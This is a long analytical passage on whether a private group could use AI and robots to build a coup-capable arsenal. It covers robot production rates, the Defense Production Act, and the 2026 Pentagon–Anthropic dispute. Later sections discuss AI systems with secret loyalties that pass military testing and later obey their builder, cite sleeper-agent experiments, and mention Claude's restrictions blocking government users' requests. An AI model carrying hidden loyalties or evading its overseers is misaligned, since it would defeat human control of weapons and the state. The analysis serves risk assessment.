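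Davidson and colleagues suggest that other troops might stay out of a coup for reasons including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, support for the plotters, confusion and inertia. They use the three coups to argue that someone who gained control of part of an automated army might not need the rest. The coups fit that situation better than they fit a private build-up, because the machines would already belong to the army, and other units might hesitate to fire on them or be unsure whose orders the machines were following.

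A private drone force could still cause confusion or intimidate commanders, but it would have no one like Rawlings's men, who won over a barracks by invoking a former ruler. Without allies inside the army, the group would need enough weapons to defeat the units that chose to fight, and it could not know in advance how many would.

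## AI and robots in place of the four powers

A group with no allies in the army needs weapons of its own, and AI and robots might let it make them without a state's command powers. AI could do much of the planning and management that wartime governments did, but it could not give a private group the legal right to compel suppliers, factory owners or workers.

### Planning and paying without compulsion

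An AI system that can read contracts and do the arithmetic could give a private group the planning staff that the War Production Board lacked in 1942. It could keep a bill of materials for every product, work out when each part has to arrive, and revise the schedule when a supplier is late. It could also help design around scarce parts. Denain and Rivière give the example of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that got simple grippers to do precise work by improving the software.

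None of this puts the group ahead of other customers, and its wait could get longer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) models what would happen if AI that could do any person's mental work arrived now. In that model, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. An outside group would compete with many other bidders, and a government that wanted the same machine tools could still put a priority rating on its order.

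AI could also bring in money, because robots that do paid work can pay for more robots. In Binder's example, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, around the clock:

$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 hours) = about 42 days

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such returns would attract outside investors, so the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings could fund. But the returns would shrink as robots multiplied and competed with one another for work.

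AI cannot supply a lawful buyer for the group's weapons, though, so robots that made them would use up money instead of earning it.

### Plants and workers

A company can convert a plant it owns without a government order. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Tesla is converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robot. In 1942, car makers had to store their single-purpose machines. Robots could make later conversions quicker, because new software can switch a general-purpose robot to a different job. The new product would still need its own moulds, fixtures and test equipment. AI would be little help if the plant belonged to someone else who refused to sell it.

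Robots can replace directed labour only where they can do the work. The plant described earlier, which assembles a million small drones a year from bought parts, needs five million hours of labour, or 2,500 people. The founder of UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to the think tank MERICS. Suppose that a robot works at half a person's speed, but for 8,000 hours a year instead of 2,000:

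5,000,000 ÷ (8,000 × ½) = 1,250 robots

The world's humanoid robot makers currently ship 1,250 robots in about a week. At $30,000 each, that many would cost $37.5 million, a tenth of the yearly wages assumed for the 2,500 people.

The supply of robots would therefore hardly limit such a plant, but their abilities might. The calculation assumes that they can do every step of the assembly and spend less than a tenth of their time charging or under repair. Assembling small drones requires dexterity, which MERICS reports humanoids still lack. The supply of robots would matter much more if the group also wanted them to make the motors, batteries and chips, or to build the factories, because they would then have to replace the workforce of several industries.

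### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, explains how robots might come to do all of that. It defines an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

They expect AI to direct human workers first. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI systems would follow what they were doing and give them instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

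2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The second comes from research on differences between firms, in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. The third assumes that people move into physical work once AI has taken over their desk jobs.

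Multiplying the factors probably overstates the gain. Good firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so the first two factors overlap. Good firms also tend to have better equipment, which AI advice cannot quickly supply, according to a footnote in the research note. Ten times the output would also require far more metal, parts and electricity. The American wartime surge drew steel and people away from other products, which an economy cannot do if it is expanding all production at once.

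AI direction might help an outside group most by reducing the number of people it needs. If AI direction made each worker six times as productive, the drone plant would need about 420 people instead of 2,500. With the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of reporting assumed earlier for each worker, the risk of at least one report in a year would fall from 92 percent to about 34 percent.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would initially take to double. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

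The first compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the research note prints billions, plainly by mistake). If all of that value had gone into new plant, the stock would have doubled in about two years:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the labour costs that the calculation leaves out. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

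The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could earn enough to buy another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn the cost of a copy in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, which the manufacturer might recover over ten years. If robots doubled every year, their makers would need new factories every year and have to recover the cost much sooner. Building factories quickly also costs more. These factors raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year, because AI would replace engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

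They trust the second method less, and it also has the weakness of valuing a robot's work at human wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. In the same appendix, they also say that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so the one-year estimate is very uncertain.

Binder reaches a similar figure from better data: American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Binder uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if robots did the work and all the surplus went into expansion. The economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. This method handles some shortages better than a simple ratio does because it counts the steel, power and machine tools each industry needs.

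Binder expects growth to be slower than that at first, with total output taking several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools to build more of them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that has all 402 industries. A group that owned only a robot factory would have to buy most of what went into its robots. It could not keep doubling unless its suppliers expanded too or diverted goods from other customers.

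A group that began making weapons early would also grow more slowly. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. In Binder's estimate, the other half goes to consumer goods, but weapons would slow growth in the same way. Suppose one group spends half its output on weapons from the start, while another reinvests everything for three years and then switches entirely to weapons. After three years, the first group has 3.5 times its original capacity and the second has 8 times. If the second could switch instantly, it would have made more weapons in total than the first within about six months of switching. A company growing this fast therefore has an economic reason to delay making weapons, as well as a legal one.

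Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Suppose that this takes three doublings, the first of which take a year each:

- after 3 years there are 8 times as many robots
- after 4.5 years there are 64 times as many
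- after 5 years and 3 months there are 512 times as many

The first three doublings take more than half of that time, so the later speed-up would not help a group that had to act within a couple of years. In the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine tiny machines that might double in number within days, as fast as fruit flies.

### Whether a year is too slow

In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader identified only as Thomas called the argument "systematically too slow" and thought it underrated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Thomas objected in particular to treating the fruit fly as an upper limit on speed, since evolution need not have produced the fastest possible design. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that the true limit might also be slower, because fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an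 economy.

This exchange was about the final stage, but Davidson also defended the earlier estimates. They assume AI that only matches top human experts, so a superintelligence might well beat them. But they also assume that people reinvest everything the robots produce. People now reinvest about 20 percent of output, and at that share each doubling would take five times as long.

Another reader argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it made, so costs would fall faster. Davidson replied that if it learned ten times as much per robot, it would make a sudden gain at the start, and costs would then fall along the same curve as before. He later accepted that the curve might be steeper for a superintelligence, or might keep falling after human engineers had run out of ideas.

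Some readers thought the estimates were too fast. One pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than a decade from exploration to a proven project, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Another noted that today's solar panels need one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a factory that ran only on solar power could not copy itself faster than that. Davidson replied that a three-year construction time for mines does not force a three-year doubling time, since robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. This works only if someone plans the mines years ahead and already has the permits.

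The objection from superintelligence is valid, because a much better engineer could shorten almost any of these times, but nobody has the experience to say by how much. The objection is also stronger for an entire economy than for a small group. A group with few factories might gain more from AI that could design weapons needing few factories, a possibility Davidson raised in his AXRP interview.

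### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would expand production, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots.

They find that building new factories causes the first delay. If money is not a constraint, a robot factory could take 6 to 9 months to build in China, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months.

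A million humanoids a year would not need an enormous amount of space. From a production target that the American company Agility Robotics has set for its 70,000-square-foot factory, Denain and Rivière derive an output of about 0.09 robots per square foot per year:

1,000,000 ÷ 0.09 = about 11 million square feet

That is less than the floor space of two Dodge-Chicago plants. By their ratios, about 4,000 people could build the factories and 4,000 to 12,000 could run them. But they calculated robots per square foot from the factory's production target, reduced by 40 percent, and the factory actually makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500 a year, a million robots would need 140 million square feet.

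The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for turning force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. Denain and Rivière's reference design includes six of the planetary type, used in load-bearing joints such as the hips, and four of the cycloidal type, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year:

- planetary: 3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids
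- cycloidal: 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

Those figures assume that every such reducer goes into a humanoid. A third type, the compact strain wave reducers used in wrists, sets the next limit at about 1 million humanoids a year. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would limit production to about 1.25 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

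The limit of 500,000 will rise. Reducers have to be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms like those in chip factories, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think that reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Under a strong demand shock, it could grow 10- to 30-fold. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if such a shock came at the end of 2027, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Designs with complicated hands, such as Tesla's current robot with about 50 actuators in each hand, could lower these figures.

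To build 100,000 humanoids a year, a group would need 600,000 planetary reducers, a fifth of current world output, and a private buyer on that scale would be easy to notice. Small drones avoid this problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits.

### Robot output in late 2026

Humanoid production has grown quickly since 2025, when it was 16,000 by Denain and Rivière's estimate. The market research firm Counterpoint gave the same figure for that year (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and over 38,000 in the first nine months (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, an annual multiplier of 3.4 and a doubling time of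 about seven months.

Growth may be slowing a little. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, so output was doubling about every six months. The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

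Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode (2026) reports about 19,100. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. A Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid. The highest is about twice the lowest, so the choice of count shifts a forecast by about one doubling.

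Almost all of these robots are Chinese, and Chinese startups have "massive state support", according to Fortune (2026). The American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. The recent growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast private industry could grow without government help.

### From 16,000 robots to a million

Raising output from 16,000 humanoids a year to a million is a 62.5-fold increase, or about six doublings. That would take three years if output doubled every six months, or six years if it doubled every year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth close to the slower rate, with shipments rising by nearly 95 percent a year to more than 510,000 in 2030.

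The starting point matters a great deal. Third-quarter shipments were running at 64,000 robots a year, two doublings above 2025. According to HumanoidMegaHub, the largest maker, AgiBot, had 28.8 percent of that quarter's market, or about 18,000 robots a year. For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical American company that makes 500.

| Starting point | Humanoids a year | Doublings to a million | Time at six months each | Time at twelve months each |
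|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 16,000 | 6.0 | 3 years | 6 years |
| World, third quarter of 2026 | 64,000 | 4.0 | 2 years | 4 years |
| AgiBot, third quarter of 2026 | 18,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Small American company | 500 | 11.0 | 5.5 years | 11 years |

These times leave out the wait for the first new factory. In China it would add 6 to 9 months, so the three years in the first row would become about three and a half. In most Western countries it would add at least two years, so three years would become at least five and six would become at least eight. Adding the whole delay makes sense for a group that has no factory yet, but it is too pessimistic for the world as a whole because companies are already building. Reducers could cause another delay. If world output doubled every six months, it would pass the present limit of 500,000 in early 2028, so reducer makers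 would have to expand by then.

A group could also buy robots instead of making them, but it would get only a share of world output. If world output starts at 64,000 a year, the share affects the wait like this:

| Group's share of world output | Humanoids a year for the group when the world makes a million | Wait until the group gets a million a year, at six-month doublings | Wait at twelve-month doublings |
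|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3.6 years | 7.3 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |

The last row is unrealistic because it would require the world to make 100 million humanoids a year. A 10 percent share would require world output of 10 million, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible for the end of 2030. Only a company with a large share of the industry could get a million humanoids a year within a few years. But a group that needed only 1,250 for a drone plant could buy them now.

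Fast growth also gives a group no advantage if everyone else grows just as fast. If a group has 1 percent of the world's robots and all owners double their stocks every year, it will still have 1 percent in ten years. To catch up with a state, the group has to grow faster than the companies that supply the state, or start earlier. Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output.

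### Robots in factories now

Few humanoids do factory work yet. Counterpoint Research estimates that 13 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney.

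Some humanoid robots work on real production lines. Yang (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that groups of AgiBot robots are making consumer electronics and car parts through partnerships with the manufacturers Longcheer and Joyson. The robot maker Galbot announced in March that it had passed acceptance on a line at the battery company CATL. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

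Factories that run without people remain rare. General Motors tried to build one in Michigan in the 1980s, but the robots could not tell car models apart, and the company eventually closed it. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* describes this attempt and reports that such factories are still out of reach for most manufacturers. About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers.

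Better AI removes one cause of the General Motors failure. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. AI models can now control some robots from camera images. This is evidence that AI can take over particular jobs in a factory, but much weaker evidence that it can run a whole factory, including making repairs and dealing with faulty parts.

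### The assumption behind the disagreement

The two estimates could both be right because they cover different stages of automation. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder calculate how fast production could grow once robots can do nearly all physical work. Denain and Rivière calculate how fast people could expand robot production before robots contribute much to it. The open question is how soon robots could do much of the work of making more robots.

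Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a threshold. They call growth "direct" when people build the robots and "replicative" when robots do. While there are still few robots, replicative growth sustains itself only if this ratio is above 1:

new robots that each robot produces in a year ÷ share of robots that wear out in a year

Suppose a fifth of the robots wear out every year. If every ten robots produce one new robot a year, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, and without human workers the stock would shrink. If they produce four, the ratio is 2 and the stock grows. Zaccone and colleagues treat replicative growth as hypothetical and do not fit that part of their model to data. Durability still matters, because robots that wore out twice as fast would have to produce twice as many successors a year to maintain the stock.

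In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and technology writer Timothy B. Lee debate whether today's robots are close to meeting such a test. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI and robots could maintain and expand themselves without any people. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years.

Cotra suspects that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing machines useful, and the tens of thousands that companies already build each year would be a starting point. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough either, because human hands are far better at sensing and handling objects, and a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is not worth buying. He expects mass use to come 10 to 20 years after a working prototype with human abilities. AgiBot, which had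 made 20,000 robots by September, partly supports him. The company told Global Times that building a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

This assumption matters most. The doublings in the example have already begun if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right, nobody yet makes the robots that should be in the first row of the table. In that case, today's sales figures do not show when someone will.

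They also disagree about how much the last few tasks that robots cannot do would limit production. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. Replying to a similar point from Cotra, Lee argues that the remaining tasks are scattered across the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone in Chile who can fix what the robots cannot.

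A group with one plant would have an easier problem, because it could buy copper from someone else's mine. It would need people only for the jobs in its own plant that robots could not do. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. During those years the group would depend on human workers, perhaps the 420 in the drone example, and any of them could quit or go to the police.

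## Contractors, officials and the state's power to stop a private build-up

Many people have a share of control over the state, though the claim treats it as something a group either has or lacks. A president can sign orders under the Defense Production Act without seizing anything, and an arms contractor can benefit from them without holding office. Officials can also use the same powers against a company, so an outside group might not only lack these powers but also have them used against it.

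### Officials who already hold the powers

Congress gave the Act's powers to the president, who has delegated most of them to department heads. Under a 2012 executive order, the agriculture secretary can prioritize orders for food, the energy secretary for energy, the health secretary for medical supplies and the transportation secretary for civil transport. The commerce secretary covers most other goods and lets the Pentagon assign priority ratings to its own contracts.

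None of these powers requires a war. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the Act has become a general-purpose economic tool, which presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes government intervention, but the Act's use for both missiles and baby formula supports the argument.

The claim therefore does not apply to a president or defence minister who wants to keep power illegally. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Officials would have little need for a new arms industry, because the army already has weapons. They would need people willing to use those weapons against the government or the public, but Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one person could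 replace them.

Courts can block an order that exceeds the law, as the Supreme Court did after Truman seized the steel mills. But somebody has to sue, and the government held the mills for almost eight weeks. Congress can let the Act lapse or refuse to fund a programme. A president who wanted 10,000 armed robots would need money that Congress had approved for that kind of purchase.

The budget is a weaker check on weapons that the army could plausibly want, because a purchase order for drones does not show whose commands they will obey. Contracting officers, lawyers and auditors might notice something wrong, unless AI had replaced them too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

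### What a contractor can borrow

A rated order gives a contractor priority only for what it needs to fill that order. A contractor with a rated order for 10,000 four-motor drones can claim priority for 40,000 motors. If it illegally used the rating to buy another 4,000 motors for its own drones, it would still have only 1,000 drones, a tenth as many as the state received.

Public money can leave a more lasting benefit, because after a contract ends a company may still have a larger factory, trained workers and suppliers that have expanded. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of the defence company L3Harris (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

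The government can also let rival contractors cooperate. Companies that share production plans or divide up work with their rivals risk prosecution under antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act protects them if they do it under a "voluntary agreement" that the government sponsors.

In a memo signed on 11 June 2026, Trump delegated the power to arrange such agreements among munitions firms to the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary. He found that limited capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for parts might impair the country's ability to produce munitions (Federal Register, 2026). Roque reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the aim was to let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude".

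The Miami Herald reports that igniters are among the scarcest weapon parts. If three missile makers depend on the same igniter factory, antitrust law makes it risky for them to tell one another how many they need and when. Under an agreement, they could compare schedules, decide who gets the next batch and share the cost of a second production line.

The protection comes with conditions:

1. The secretary must consult the attorney general and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and needs the attorney general's approval before starting talks with companies. Trump's memo repeats this requirement.
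2. An agreement takes effect only if the attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
3. The companies must keep records that antitrust officials can inspect.
4. The protection covers only what companies do under the agreement. A company that somebody sues has to prove that it qualifies, and it gets no protection if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

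An agreement gives companies no power over anyone outside it, so they cannot make a supplier serve them or stop a competitor from buying the same parts. *Trump taps defence act to boost US weapons stockpiles* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that it was also unclear at first what the agreements would add to the administration's existing work with contractors. The memo is evidence that officials thought antitrust law was holding back production, but not that removing this barrier would raise output much.

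A contractor that wanted weapons for itself would also have the government watching its factory. The Pentagon inspects and takes delivery of what it buys, so it would be well placed to notice missing parts or unexplained production.

The more serious danger is that a supplier might keep control of its products after the army accepts them. Davidson and colleagues describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which would pass security tests, go into service in military robots and later act for the person who had them built. They think AI company leaders pose the greatest risk of this. The company would not need a private build-up, because the state would have built the force with its own money and powers.

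This route depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on testers failing to find the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents", AI models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The experiments show that hidden behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence that anyone could keep it hidden while a military tested thousands of robots.

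### Licences, export controls and antitrust

Someone who builds weapons without a government contract may break the law long before attacking anyone. In the United States, a company that makes military weapons as a business must register with the State Department even if it exports nothing. It needs a federal licence to make explosives, and inspectors can visit its premises. Private citizens generally cannot own machine guns made since 1986. These laws let the police shut down an illegal weapons plant without proving that its owners were planning a coup.

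Officials have less reason to inspect a company that makes civilian robots or delivery drones. Without other evidence of its plans, they might have no case against it under arms law until it began making weapons.

Export controls can badly damage a company that depends on foreign parts. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips, and 24 days after the ban it announced it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. Washington could not use export controls to stop an American company from buying American parts, but China could withhold motors and magnets from that company, as it has withheld drone parts from the resistance in Myanmar.

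Antitrust law is better suited to stopping growth by acquisition. Companies must notify the government of large mergers and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can ask for more information. Officials can then sue to block the deal. A company that builds its own factories has no merger to report, and American law does not forbid it from becoming dominant by making better products.

Officials can sue a dominant company for illegally shutting out rivals, but this takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025 and refused to break up the company.

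The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand records and reports from companies. In 2023 Biden issued an order that used this power to make AI developers report on the training of their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports could help officials notice a company's growing capabilities before it made any weapons, but only if the president chose to collect them.

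### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government used several of its powers against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic was not making weapons, and it already supplied the Pentagon under a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department. The Pentagon then asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

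On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to give in or be labelled a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting cases, pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the two threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it. Hegseth never used the Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether it could force a company to change its terms in this way.

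| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bans military contractors from doing business with it | 3 |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply chain risk | 7 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts | 13 |
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the measures before her | 30 |
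| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation | 43 |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules mostly for Anthropic | 184 |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation | 213 |

The two announcements of 27 February cited no legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Agencies acted on them anyway. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that day, and the agency that runs the government's shared AI service suspended all of Anthropic's models.

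Anthropic had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different routes of appeal, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law she was considering did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

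The Pentagon's justification, set out in a four-page memo, was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead deliver a sabotaged update. This is close to the danger of secret loyalties, but Judge Lin found no real basis to suspect Anthropic of it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models of its kind. If so, the Pentagon's general concern about hidden behaviour applies to every supplier of such models.

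The appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. It found, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, rather than because of the company's views on regulating AI.

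The Pentagon's case is stronger if one sets aside how it treated Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a reason to choose another supplier, which her ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not justify a ban on business unrelated to the military.

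On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

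The government's measures had effects beyond what the law required. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

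But the government did not stop Anthropic from developing AI or selling it to other customers. A private build-up would be similarly hard to stop by cancelling contracts if most of its money came from civilian business. To close its factories, officials would need a court order, a law that let them take over the plants, or evidence of a crime.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". By April, agencies were reportedly starting to use its new Mythos model. This gives some support to the worry that a company with uniquely capable AI could become too useful for the state to confront.

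### Whether the state would act in time

Davidson and colleagues think that opposition to a company with enormous industrial power might come too late, because lawsuits and legislation are slow and the company could obscure what it owns. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the company is growing:

growth during the delay = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this formula to several past government actions, using doubling times of six months and of one year. None of these actions was against a private army.

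| Action | Time taken | Growth if output doubles every year | Growth if output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ultimatum to government-wide ban | 3 days | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Ventilators, 2020: Trump's order under the Defense Production Act to a contract with General Motors | 12 days | 2% | 5% |
| ZTE: export ban to the end of its main operations | 24 days | 5% | 10% |
| Defense Production Act: outbreak of the Korean War to Truman's signature | 75 days | 15% | 33% |
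| Anthropic: lawsuit to Judge Lin's final ruling | 171 days | 38% | 91% |
| Google: lawsuit to decision on remedies | 4.9 years | About 30-fold | About 900-fold |

Davidson and colleagues are clearly right about antitrust lawsuits. Congress can act within months if a war or another obvious emergency has already convinced its members of the need. Presidents and ministers can act within days, which is fast enough even against a company that doubles its output every six months.

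But the fast cases were easier than stopping a private build-up would be. Officials already knew which company they wanted to act against. General Motors had begun preparing to make ventilators before Trump's order, and ZTE could not operate without American parts. Officials facing a private build-up would first have to find out what the company was making and agree that it was a threat.

Hidden ownership would mainly delay that discovery. Once officials know about a network of companies, they can often cover all of it with one order. Hegseth's designation, for example, applied to Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates as well. A company with enough factories to challenge an army would also be hard to hide, even if its ownership were unclear, because anyone could see the buildings and suppliers would notice the orders.

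Courts can also slow the state down. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and they stayed suspended for the five months until her final ruling. A company suspected of preparing a coup could ask for the same protection, and a judge might grant it if the officials' evidence was weak. Judges may be more cautious during a war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, it said it was reluctant to override the Pentagon during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

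There might also be no plot to discover for a long time. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible coup plotters would start out wanting much more modest power. If a company's leaders decided to turn against the government after years of ordinary business, investigators might have only weeks to notice and stop the switch to making weapons.
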